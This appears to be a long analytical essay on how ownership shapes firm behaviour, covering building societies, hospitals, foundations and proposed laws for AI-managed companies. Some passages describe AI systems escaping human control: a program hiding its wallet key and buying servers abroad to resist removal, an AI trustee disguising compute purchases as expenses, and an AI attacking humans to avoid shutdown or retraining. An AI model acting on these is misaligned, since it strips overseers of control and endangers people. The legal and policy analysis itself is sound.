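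Building societies that became banks offered their customers worse interest rates. Heffernan (2005), in *The effect of UK building society conversion on pricing behaviour*, compared monthly rates at eight converted societies with those at societies that stayed mutual between 1995 and 2001. After conversion, savings rates were permanently lower and mortgage rates permanently higher. *The Differential Returns Offered by Mutually Owned and Proprietary UK Depository Institutions*, which studied deposit accounts from 1993 to 2000, likewise found that building societies paid more than banks on most types of account. The converted societies generally paid even less than other banks, perhaps because they had inherited many loyal savers who were slow to move their money.

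In the first half of 2019, building societies paid an average of 0.92% on instant-access savings, compared with 0.50% across all British lenders, according to *Savers £450 million better off with building societies* (2019) by the BSA, the societies' trade association. On fixed-term and notice accounts they paid 1.31%, compared with 0.97%. A saver with £10,000 would have earned £42 more a year in an instant-access account, or £34 more in a fixed-term or notice account. Both gaps were wider than in 2016, so competition was not closing them.

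Shareholders did well at first. In *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies*, Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell matched each converting society with a mutual and a bank that had a similar return on assets in the year before the conversion. In the three years after conversion, the typical converted society earned a return on equity of 26.0%, compared with 13.6% for the mutuals.

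Much of this increase may have come from holding less capital. Shiwakoti and colleagues found no significant rise in the converted societies' return on assets, while their capital fell relative to their assets. A lender that earns £1 on every £100 of assets makes 12.5% on its equity if it has £8 of capital. With £4, it makes 25% but can absorb only half the losses.

The converted societies took other risks as well. Before conversion, they got about 75% of their funds from ordinary savers. This fell to 69% as they borrowed more from financial markets, where lenders can withdraw quickly. They also set aside more for bad debts than the mutuals did, and put slightly less of their lending into home mortgages.

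None of the ten building societies that gave up mutual ownership survives as an independent company. The government nationalized Northern Rock in February 2008, and other lenders took over Halifax (by then part of HBOS) and Alliance & Leicester during the financial crisis. The government also took over Bradford & Bingley's mortgages, while Santander bought its savings accounts and branches. Shiwakoti and colleagues blame changes in the business model, a thinner capital base and the loss of market funding in the crisis. Not all ten failed, however. Four had joined other lenders instead of floating on the stock market, and Barclays and Santander bought Woolwich and Abbey National well before the crisis. The Dunfermline Building Society collapsed in 2009 even though it had stayed mutual.

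### Was it really the owners?

The societies that converted were large and successful rather than a random sample, and they already got slightly less of their funding from ordinary savers than the mutuals did (75% compared with 79%). But the two groups were broadly similar before conversion and diverged afterward, as one would expect if conversion had an effect.

A more serious problem is that conversion also changed the rules. By law, a building society has to put at least 75% of its assets into loans secured on homes and raise at least half its funds from members. A bank faces neither limit. Some of the caution that economists attribute to customer ownership may therefore be due to the law. The prices are harder to explain by the law, because no rule made building societies pay savers more. Shiwakoti and colleagues also cite a similar pattern in the United States, where Benjamin Esty found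 that savings and loan associations invested more in risky assets after they converted.

Managers may matter as much as owners. A mutual's customers each have a tiny stake and can't sell it, so they have little reason to watch the directors. When a building society converted to shareholder ownership, its chief executive and directors typically got large pay rises, and Shiwakoti and colleagues concluded in earlier research that the prospect of higher pay was a main reason for converting. If so, the managers of customer-owned firms served themselves by persuading the customers to sell. Building societies also took different amounts of risk before the First World War than between the wars, and large societies differed from small ones, although all were mutuals. In *The Paradox of Success*, Samy (2011) looks to growth, competition and managers' self-interest for an explanation.

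If mutual managers waste money, converting to shareholder ownership should make firms more efficient, but the evidence is mixed. Among the studies that Shiwakoti and colleagues review, one finds that American life insurers that converted between 1995 and 2004 became more efficient, while another finds no improvement among those that converted before 1995. In Britain, the management expenses of converted societies rose relative to those of societies that stayed mutual.

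Competition makes the forms more alike in some respects. Italian cooperatives and capitalist firms changed their use of capital by about the same amount, and the two forms survived equally well in Uruguayan manufacturing. But competition did not remove the differences in pay, job security or interest rates, even over a decade or more. Most of the measured effects are modest, such as a 14% difference in wages or less than half a percentage point of interest on a savings account. The plywood result is much larger, but it comes from only 11 cooperatives in one industry.

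### From human members to AI owners

Every owner in these studies was a person or acted for people, but the results can still test the optimist's premise that competition makes all firms maximize profit. If it did, a building society could not have paid savers more than a bank for years and stayed in business. An AI owner that wanted something other than profit might have similar room to pursue it.

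In these studies, members treated themselves well in whatever dealings they had with the firm. Plywood workers kept their jobs, and savers got better rates. An AI system that owned a plywood mill but did no work there would not have the workers' reason to protect jobs, so it would probably behave like the investors in the comparison. A group of AI systems that owned a data center as a mutual might charge themselves very little for computing, but human nonmembers who rented space there would have no claim to the same price.

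The owners of these firms all spent their income in much the same way. A plywood worker and a bank shareholder both buy things that people want, so comparing their firms cannot show what would happen if owners spent their income on computing. The firms were also a small part of their economies. Cooperatives employed only 4% of Italian workers in 1996, too few to have much effect on what the whole country produced. If AI systems owned most firms, their spending could change prices throughout the economy, and comparing individual firms would not show by how much.

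Automation poses a particular problem for worker ownership, because members keep their claim on the firm only while they work there. Some theorists expect successful cooperatives to replace retiring members with hired workers, so that fewer people share the profits until only one owner remains. Putterman reports few real cases of this, and Burdín notes that earlier research found no support for it in Uruguay. But hired workers can ask to become members, and software that replaces them might never ask. If machines took over 90 of the 100 jobs in the table factory, the last ten members could be very rich, and the firm would still be a worker cooperative. A mutual would not shrink in the same way, because its members are its customers, who will still need insurance and somewhere to keep their savings.

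## How do firms behave when no person owns them?

The members of a cooperative or a mutual can vote to pay themselves its profits, but nobody can do this at a nonprofit hospital or at the Danish foundation that controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. In Japan, groups of companies held so many of one another's shares that outside shareholders could not force them to pay out their profits either. All these organizations have had human managers, so they are an imperfect guide to AI-owned firms, but we can still learn from them what can happen to profit that no person has the power to demand.

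### The rule against paying out profits

If a nonprofit hospital takes in $100 million a year and spends $95 million, the nondistribution constraint bars its directors from paying themselves the other $5 million. They can spend it on a new ward, invest it in government bonds, or use it to lower fees. They can draw reasonable salaries, but they can't sell the hospital and keep the proceeds.

Hansmann argues that this rule protects people who can't check what they are paying for. A nursing home, for example, can save money by sedating its residents so that they need less attention, and their families may never find out. A manager who can't keep the savings has less reason to do this, but also less reason to run the home well. Hansmann thinks pride, professionalism and belief in the organization's goals have to make up for the weaker incentive.

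Markets put less pressure on nonprofits too. Shareholders who could earn 8% elsewhere would eventually take their money out of a company that earned 1%. A nonprofit with $100 million of capital and a 1% return can keep operating, and after 20 years it will have $122 million. So Fama and Jensen's idea that forms of organization survive by serving customers cheaply is less convincing for nonprofits.

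### What hospitals did with a windfall

In 1990, California began making extra payments to hospitals with many poor patients. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, used this program to test whether nonprofits behave differently from other hospitals. A hospital qualified if at least 25% of its costs came from uninsured patients and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. It received between $240 and $1,052 for each day it treated a Medicaid patient, on top of the usual fee. Treating uninsured patients remained as unprofitable as before.

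Duggan followed 397 hospitals. In 1990, 209 of them were nonprofit, 104 were for-profit and 84 belonged to governments.

| | Nonprofit | For-profit | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Medicaid patients, 1990 | 45.1% | 12.4% | 42.5% |
| Share of Medicaid patients, 1995 | 55.8% | 14.9% | 29.3% |
| Share of uninsured patients, 1990 | 47.9% | 14.5% | 37.6% |
| Share of uninsured patients, 1995 | 41.5% | 10.5% | 48.0% |
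| Rise in net worth per $100 of subsidy | $85 | $100 | none |

Nonprofit hospitals responded to the subsidy as strongly as for-profit hospitals did, which suggests that their managers did not care less about profit because they could not keep it. Both kinds of private hospital took the newly profitable Medicaid patients from public hospitals and left the public hospitals with more of the uninsured.

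Nonprofit hospitals also did not spend more of the windfall on care, as they should have if their managers cared more about the poor. Neither their operating costs nor their spending on buildings and equipment rose with the subsidy. Nearly all the money went into financial assets, as it did at for-profit hospitals, and the difference between $85 and $100 is within the margin of error. Public hospitals gained nothing, because local governments cut their own subsidies by about as much as the program paid.

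The infant death rate in California fell from 0.75% of births in 1990 to 0.59% in 1995. But the rate fell no faster in places where many newborns on Medicaid had moved from public to private hospitals, or where the local hospitals had received the most money.

This is fairly strong evidence that the nondistribution constraint alone does not make a hospital generous. It is weaker evidence about other nonprofits, because hospitals depend on fees far more than on donations. Hospitals that save money for five years might also spend it on patients later. The for-profit hospitals did not pass their windfalls on to shareholders, just as the lawsuit winners in Blanchard and colleagues' study mostly kept theirs, so for at least several years, having owners made little difference to how a hospital used the money.

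Other evidence on hospitals supports this. *Policies to Hold Nonprofit Hospitals Accountable*, from the Center for American Progress, reports little difference in quality between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals in the United States, even though the nonprofits had tax exemptions worth $24.6 billion in 2011. The gap between private and public hospitals may be larger. In later research, Duggan and his co-authors found that public hospitals admitted 8.5% fewer patients after private organizations took them over, according to a summary by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

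### Deaths in nursing homes

Ownership seems to matter more in nursing homes. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) reports that over two thirds of American nursing homes are for-profit, and that many earlier studies found for-profit homes gave worse care than nonprofit ones. But the two kinds of home may attract different residents, so a simple comparison can mislead.

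*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines what happened when private equity funds bought for-profit nursing homes. These funds buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years. Fund managers typically keep 20% of the gain, which gives them an unusually strong interest in profit. The study identifies 1,674 homes bought in 128 deals and uses the records of 4.2 million short-stay patients.

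After a private equity fund bought them, the homes admitted healthier patients, which hid part of the effect on deaths. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using how far each patient lived from a home owned by such a fund. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, and this distance has little to do with how ill they are. After the correction, going to a fund-owned home raised a patient's chance of dying during the stay or within 90 days by about 11%. Roughly one patient in six dies in that period anyway, so the increase is about 18 deaths per 1,000 patients. Gupta and colleagues estimate about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

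Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after the purchases, while the homes' interest payments more than tripled. Deaths rose by a larger percentage among patients who were less ill to begin with, and some patients may have benefited. The funds may have picked homes that differed from others in ways the data do not capture.

Gupta and colleagues compared two kinds of for-profit ownership, and people ultimately stood to gain under both. They deliberately left out nonprofit homes, so their results can't show how many deaths a nonprofit would have prevented. But their findings fit Hansmann's argument that a strong claim on profit is dangerous where customers can't judge quality. Such a claim on profit may do less damage in hospitals, where doctors and insurers also watch what happens to patients.

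### Companies that belong to a foundation

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in an ordinary company. The company's founder usually set it up to keep the business going after his death. *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) lists Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg, Bosch, Rolex and Ikea among the companies with such owners. In Denmark, foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies, according to Hansmann and Thomsen (2018). The members of a Danish foundation's board choose their own successors, and their pay doesn't depend on the company's profit. Draheim and Franke (2017) note that German industrial foundations have no owners themselves.

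Foundation-owned companies don't seem to waste a lot of money, though they should if managers need owners to keep them in check. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, used accounts from the 300 largest Danish companies for 1982–1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the others. Hansmann cites a later comparison by Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, in which foundation-controlled companies on the Danish stock exchange performed about as well as investor-controlled ones. One of their measures was Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Across the Nordic countries, foundation-owned companies earn similar profits to listed companies with ordinary investors, but they take less risk and grow more slowly.

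*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) examines whether these owners also think further ahead. It reports that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than companies with other owners. Most of the foundations' charters oblige them to keep the company going, so longer survival is not surprising, and it doesn't prove that the company was worth keeping. A *Corrigendum* (2019) disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the research.

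Founders probably give foundations their successful companies more often than their failing ones, which would make foundation ownership look better than it is. Other people also monitor these companies. Novo Nordisk's foundation holds about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes, so most of the shares belong to outside investors who care about the price. Hansmann adds that a foundation's board may see the company mainly as a source of revenue, and so press its managers for profit much as an investor would. In October 2025, when Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the weight-loss drug market, its chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after failing to agree with the foundation on how to renew the board.

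The profits reach people, though not as dividends. Danish industrial foundations gave DKK 18.1 billion to charitable purposes in 2023, more than half of it for research and innovation, according to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*. That is about DKK 3,000 per resident, though no resident had a right to demand it. Employees seem to benefit too. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of the evidence, reports that these companies pay well and dismiss fewer people, but warns that the model depends on good governance, which should not be taken for granted.

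### Who gets the money and who gets the votes

A foundation can hold the claim on profit and the control of the company together, but many arrangements separate them.

| Company | Who has the claim on profit | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch | A charitable foundation, with about 94% of the capital | A separate industrial trust, with about 93% of the votes |
| Patagonia | An environmental nonprofit, with 98% of the shares | A purpose trust, with all the votes |
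| OpenAI | A foundation (about 26% in October 2025), Microsoft, employees and other investors | The foundation, which appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | Investors and employees | A purpose trust, which can elect up to a majority of directors, and shareholders |

A purpose trust serves a stated goal instead of named people. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue a trustee who cheats them. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so its founder or the law has to give somebody else the right to enforce it. The Chouinard family, who owned the clothing company Patagonia, put its voting shares into a purpose trust in 2022 and gave all the other shares to the Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit. Holdfast receives whatever Patagonia pays out but can't vote for its directors.

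OpenAI began as a nonprofit and reorganized its business in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the new company and a right to more shares if their price rose enough. If the company had then paid a $10 billion dividend, the foundation would have received about $2.6 billion for its charitable work, and the rest would have gone to Microsoft, employees and other investors. The foundation's percentage can shrink when the company sells new shares, but the foundation keeps its power to appoint and remove directors because that power comes from special voting rights.

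Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has control but no financial claim on the company. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors, up to a majority of the board. The trustees own no part of the company, and they choose their own successors. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, so the people with the financial claim can still take back control.

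At both companies, most of the profit would go to ordinary shareholders. If the arrangements work, it will be by changing what the companies do before they make a profit. Neither has existed long enough to compare with the Danish foundations.

### Companies that own one another

A company that owned itself, like Dan-Cohen's imaginary Personless Corporation, might not even need a foundation. *Persons, Things and Corporations* (Iwai, 1999) explains why this is conceivable. In law, a corporation is both a person that owns its assets and a thing that its shareholders own. A corporation can therefore own another corporation, and in principle it could own itself.

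The law prevents this mainly by taking away votes. Shares that a company buys back and keeps, called treasury shares, carry no votes. Suppose a company has issued 100 shares and buys back 60. If its directors could vote those 60, they could keep re-electing themselves. Because they can't, anybody who holds 21 of the other 40 controls the company, so the buyback concentrates control among the remaining shareholders. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, also denies a vote to shares that a company holds through a subsidiary it controls. When Iwai wrote, Germany and France still prohibited most buybacks, and Japan had only recently begun to relax its ban.

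Companies can get around these rules by holding each other's shares. If company A holds most of B, and B holds most of A, neither votes its own shares, but their managers can keep each other in office. Some countries limit such holdings. At the time, French law barred a company from holding shares in any company that owned more than 10% of it, and a Japanese bank could hold no more than 5% of any domestic company.

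Iwai shows that a larger group could respect these limits and still own itself. Suppose twelve companies each hold 5% of every other. Each company then has eleven friendly shareholders, who together hold

(12 − 1) × 5% = 55%

of its shares. Eleven companies would fall just short, with exactly 50%. If each company held only 1% of the others, the group would need 52 members.

Outsiders still hold 45% of each company, and this claim can be worth more than it seems. Suppose each company earns $100 from its own business and pays out everything it receives. Its dividend D is the $100 plus the dividends it gets from the other eleven:

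D = 100 + 0.55D.

D is therefore about $222, and outsiders receive 45% of it, or $100. The companies pass some money among themselves, but all the profit eventually reaches the outsiders. If each company pays out only half of what it receives, outsiders get about $31 per company. If the companies pay nothing, outsiders get nothing, and with 45% of the votes they can't do much about it. Cross-shareholding therefore removes people's control first, and their income then depends on what the managers decide.

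Large Japanese companies came fairly close to having no human owners. In 1989, the core companies of the Sumitomo group held on average 27.5% of one another's shares. Banks and business partners outside a group usually supported the managers too. In a survey of 586 listed companies from the early 1990s, 84% believed that friendly shareholders held more than half of their shares.

Their managers faced little threat of takeover by outsiders. Iwai counts three takeover bids in Japan between 1971 and 1990, compared with 1,032 in the United States between 1985 and 1990. In a 1988 survey that asked managers for their three most important goals, 63% of the Americans named capital gains for shareholders, but only 2.7% of the Japanese did. The Japanese managers most often chose new products and operations (61%) and market share (51%). Only 73 American companies replied, compared with 724 Japanese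 ones, but the gap is too wide to be due to sampling error.

Outside shareholders mostly got small, steady dividends. Many companies paid ¥5 a year on a share with a face value of ¥50, in good years and bad. Iwai concludes that managers in Japan worked for the survival and growth of the company itself. Cross-shareholding may not fully explain this, because lifetime employment and close ties to banks probably encouraged it too. Customers and employees could do well under such managers, because a company needed both to grow. Banks and companies have since sold many of their cross-shareholdings.

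### What held them to their purposes

Iwai points out that a corporation can act only through people, however independent it is in law. The same is true of foundations and trusts, and most of the safeguards around them assume that people make the decisions. That assumption would no longer hold if the law allowed an AI system to replace the trustees of a foundation that owns a company.

An AI trustee would still have a charter to follow, and might follow it more closely than people do, but charters are often vague. Many require the foundation to act in the company's best interest, which could mean keeping it alive, making it as large as possible or selling it to a better owner. Human trustees choose between these readings partly by asking what other people would find reasonable, and an AI trustee might choose quite differently.

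Regulators and courts would also remain, though they don't always do much. The patients of a nonprofit hospital usually can't sue its directors for misusing its money, so enforcement falls to public officials, such as state attorneys general in the United States. These officials can influence a firm, as in May 2025, when, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI gave up a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. But IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* notes that enforcement varies from place to place. Courts could freeze an AI trustee's accounts or replace it, but they could not threaten it as they threaten a human trustee, who may lose her savings, career or freedom if she steals.

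The nondistribution constraint would restrain an AI trustee much less than a human one. In one theory that Duggan describes, nonprofit managers who can't take profit home spend it on perks such as a large office, and they work less hard for profit because they value perks less than cash. But an AI trustee that wanted computing power could have the foundation buy it, which would be just as good for the AI as buying it with its own money. The purchase would look like an ordinary expense, and the foundation would not have distributed anything.

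An AI system might also lack the pride and professionalism Hansmann describes, or have more of them, depending on how its developers trained it. Nobody could assume it had them, as people tend to do with a retired judge or professor. A board of several people also offers some protection because its members tend to make different mistakes, while copies of one AI model might all make the same ones.

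Employees provide another check in some countries. In Germany, they fill a third of the supervisory board seats at companies with more than 500 employees and half at those with more than 2,000, as Draheim and Franke note. Bosch's workers therefore have a say in how managers run the company, although they don't own it. If machines replaced so many of them that fewer than 500 were left, Bosch would no longer have to give employees any seats.

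## Can an AI system legally own a firm?

An AI system can't own shares, or anything else, in its own name under American law today. Only legal persons, meaning human beings and organizations such as corporations, can own property, sign contracts and sue. The law treats software as property. If a man left $1 million to a chatbot in his will, the gift would fail because the chatbot isn't a legal person and couldn't receive it.

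Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for copyright in a picture and named his AI system as the author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, partly because copyright belongs first to the author and a machine can't own property.

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) passed laws that deny personhood to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. None of these laws separately bars AI systems from owning property, but that follows from denying them personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would explicitly bar AI systems from holding title to land, patents, bank accounts or shares. Any assets associated with an AI system would belong to the people or organizations responsible for it. In Kentucky, a state representative plans a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and can't shield anyone from criminal liability, according to James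 (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

A law that only denies personhood to AI doesn't affect a company in which software makes all the decisions, because the company is itself a legal person. Ohio's bill would also bar AI systems from serving as directors or managers. But American courts normally apply the law of the state that chartered a company to decide who may run it, so an Ohio ban might not reach a company chartered in Delaware.

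### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern described the best-known way through this gap in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A limited liability company (LLC) has members instead of shareholders, and they can set its rules almost as they like in a private contract called an operating agreement. Suppose Dana has written a program that rents out computing power.

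1. She forms an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She transfers the program and $100,000 to the company.
3. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever the program decides, and must carry on even if it has no members.
4. She resigns.

If this works, the company keeps its money and can still sign contracts and sue. The program decides what to do with the profits, and no person can demand them or replace the program. The program owns nothing, so the company is strictly an ownerless entity with an AI manager, but in practice this would differ little from having an AI owner.

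The weak point is Dana's resignation, which leaves the LLC without members. Under the model statute that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override this rule, because it isn't on the statute's list of rules that members must accept. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer doubt that a court would agree. The 90 days look like a grace period for cases such as the death of a sole member, when the heirs need time to sort things out. An agreement among members is also an odd idea when the LLC has none.

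A variant avoids the 90-day rule by using two LLCs, each the sole member of the other. Each formally has a member, so neither dissolves, but no human owns either one. This is the smallest possible version of Iwai's ring of companies. A judge might not accept the arrangement, and no court seems to have ruled on this variant or the original.

Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, thought such objections would matter little. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that people could use many existing legal forms to create algorithmic entities, meaning legal entities that an algorithm controls. States and countries compete for company registration fees, and a company from one place can usually do business in another, so one permissive jurisdiction would be enough for these entities to operate widely. LoPucki was mostly worried about crime, since nobody can imprison an algorithm.

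Authorities might not notice such a company either. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a rule that would have made them report the people who ultimately own or control them. Still, LoPucki's argument seems stronger against bans on registration than against court orders. Wherever a company registers, a judge in the place where it keeps its bank account or servers can often freeze them.

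### Delaware's AI company

Delaware, the legal home of more than two thirds of the Fortune 500, is considering a type of company designed for AI managers. The proposal, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), is a draft from June 2 with no sponsor or bill number. Nobody had introduced it in the legislature by November 19 (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). In October, the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026).

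An Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, would have an AI agent as its manager and exactly one member. The member could be a person or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. If an AIC lost its AI manager, the member would have to run the company and appoint another agent within 30 days.

The profits would belong to the member, and either the member or the agent could decide to pay them out, so the agent could not block a payout in order to reinvest everything. The member could also retrain the agent, or dissolve the company and take whatever was left after its debts. The agent would have no claim on the money and no right to keep its job. Quinn describes a real store in San Francisco, Andon Market, where an AI agent named Luna sets prices and hires employees. An AIC would give such an arrangement its own legal form without making Luna an owner.

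To get limited liability, the member would have to put in cash and keep the company "adequately capitalized". The Secretary of State would set a minimum, say $50,000. The company would have to hold at least that much in cash, and its assets would have to exceed its debts plus the minimum. An AIC with $200,000 in debts would therefore need more than $250,000 in assets. If it had $300,000 in assets, including $90,000 in cash, it could pay the member up to $40,000, as long as it could still pay its bills and had enough capital for its business. A member who followed these rules would lose the liability shield only for fraud, willful violations of law, or letting the company act outside its stated purpose.

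Bayern's zero-member method would not work for an AIC, because an AIC with no member dissolves and the operating agreement can't change that. Two AICs also can't own each other, because the draft provides that "An AIC may not be the member of an AIC."

But the Delaware General Assembly draft has no rule about who owns the member. If an ordinary LLC and an AIC are each other's sole member, both have a member and no AIC is a member of another AIC, yet no human has a claim on the profits. The draft does not expressly forbid this. The member must name a human representative, but that person need not receive anything.

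Officials could stop an AIC from operating without a human owner behind it. Every AIC would need approval from a committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, and the state could shut one down for acting against public policy. But the committee would have to ask who is behind every applicant, because only organizations can apply for the test program, even though the rules for AICs themselves allow a person to be the member.

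The program would last 30 months, and each company would have to finish its test within 24. AICs could not engage in banking, and during the test they could apparently deal only with other organizations, because the draft defines their trading partners as entities and excludes individuals. Delaware would therefore learn something about how AI-run firms treat their business partners, but very little about how they treat shoppers.

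Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that a ban on AI-run businesses would fail and that the businesses would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. A legal form at least gives injured people something to sue. They also cite a 2023 *Science* essay that Nay co-wrote, which argued that existing law in several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company.

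Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay have their own interests in the program, because Patibanda-Sanchez is the official who would run it and Nay founded the firm that is building it (Stan, *Delaware AIC*, 2026). Quinn adds that many of the records companies give the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law. The public could look up the name of an AIC's member but might not be able to find out who was behind it.

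### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a similar idea at the end of May 2026, as part of a new companies law. President Javier Milei defended it in June after the writer Yuval Noah Harari warned against it, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026). The bill would create an "Automated Company" that does business through algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees and no humans for its ordinary management (Bianchi, *Avanza la ley de empresas sin empleados en Argentina*, 2026). Such a company would have to include "Automated" in its name, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*.

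In Bianchi's account, the legal person is the company, although news reports often describe the bill as giving legal personality to AI. The company still has partners who put in capital and would presumably receive the profits, as in any other company. Like Delaware's draft, the bill is about AI managers and doesn't make an AI system the owner.

The argument in Argentina is mostly about liability. At present, if a company falsely denies that somebody worked for it, a judge can make its partners and directors pay personally. The bill would limit the partners' losses to what they invested. Alelí Prevignano, a labor lawyer who advises the country's main union confederation, told Bianchi that a company with no workers has no obligations to workers. On this view, the new legal form would mainly help companies that hide their workers.

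The bill was in a Senate committee at the end of July and had not become law by late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) quoted experts who called it a leap into the void. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also allow automated companies but adds rules on identifying their real owners and on human responsibility.

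### Holding the keys

An AI system can control money without legal title to it. Anyone who has a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a long secret number, can use the wallet, and the network doesn't check whether the user is a person. Bayern suggested in 2014 that ordinary bank accounts could work the same way, with a passcode and no named owner.

Suppose Dana's program creates its own wallet, never shows her the key, and earns $10,000 from customers. The money is probably legally hers, since the program is her property and can't own anything, but she can't spend it. If a court ordered her to hand the money to her creditors, she couldn't comply. If she switched the program off, the money might be lost for good. She is much like a shareholder whose company never pays a dividend, except that she can't sell her shares or vote out the board.

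The program's control has limits too. It has to run on a computer whose operator may be able to copy the key from memory. Companies that issue digital tokens worth a dollar each can freeze them. A program would be harder to remove from control if it paid for its own servers in several countries and stored its wealth in a currency without an issuer.

### When nobody can find the owner

The problem gets worse if nobody knows that Dana owns the program. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles from the web, emails them to subscribers and takes payments. The newsletter would keep running even if the record of its ownership disappeared. The economist Tyler Cowen has raised a related case in which AI agents create other agents without anyone's instructions, and he thinks nobody owns the new agents.

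Fagan is especially concerned about taxes. Suppose two programs offer the same tax-filing service, and each spends $90 to serve a group of customers. One has a known owner, charges $100, pays $2 in tax on its $10 profit and has $8 left. The other has no traceable owner and pays no tax, so it can charge $98 and still have $8 left. Customers who see no difference will choose the cheaper one. Over time, the untraceable service could drive out the one with a known owner, even though it is no better at filing taxes.

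This is a problem for the optimist's argument, because market selection is supposed to be neutral about who owns a firm, and here it favors the firm with no human owner. Customers save $2, the government loses $2, and the remaining $8 goes to nobody. A person might also hide her ownership on purpose, by programming an AI system to do her bidding, renouncing ownership and enjoying its services tax-free.

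Fagan would use old property rules to give such programs new owners. If a program can be traced, he would apply accession, the rule that something new belongs to the owner of the thing it came from, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Dana would own any agents that her agent created. Accession also works for an untraceable program on a server that only one person or company uses.

If an untraceable program runs on a big cloud provider's machines, Fagan would apply the rule of first possession, by which Roman law gave unowned things, such as wild animals, to the first person who took them. The program would go to whoever first gained decrypted access to it and took custody. The new owner would pay the taxes and have a reason to invest in improvements. If capturing a program cost more than it was worth, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

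First possession would restore a human claim on the profits, which most proposals in this area would not do. It would also reward people for breaking into software. A thief could claim to have believed that the program had no owner, so courts would need a way to establish that nobody owned it. The hardest AI systems to capture would be those that were good at protecting their keys, which might therefore also be good at making money.

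### Should the law let AI systems own property?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems should be able to own property openly, make contracts and sue for damages, mainly to protect people. In their view, the danger comes from AI systems that are roughly as capable as humans and have goals that humans don't share. If such a system is mere property, people may switch it off or retrain it at any time, so it has little to lose by attacking them first. People who realize this also have a reason to strike first.

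The table gives invented payoffs, with the humans' payoff first.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, when mutual peace would have given each of them 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If peace also allows years of trade worth another 5 to each side, mutual peace is worth 8 to each, while attacking a peaceful partner still gets only 4. But an AI system has little reason to trade if people can confiscate whatever it earns, which is why Salib and Goldstein want it to have property and contract rights.

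Mutual attack is still stable in this version, because a side that expects an attack gets 1 by fighting and 0 by keeping the peace. Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. The gains from trade also have to last, because if people eventually had so little to offer that trade was worth less than 1 to the AI system, it would again do better by attacking.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't make premise 3 true. People might be safer, but they could benefit from AI-owned firms only in ways other than ownership, such as by buying from them or selling to them.

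Salib and Goldstein's later work keeps humans as owners. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the difficulty of telling AI systems apart, which Perrier also raised, and proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Its owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the law would treat an action as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The manager could pass limited permissions on to other AI systems.

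Arbel and colleagues argue that this would also sort AI systems into stable groups. Every AI system needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so managers would share control only with systems whose goals matched their own. A-corps that chose badly would lose their assets and go out of business. The remaining A-corps would respond to fines and lawsuits much as ordinary firms do, because damages would take resources they wanted for something else.

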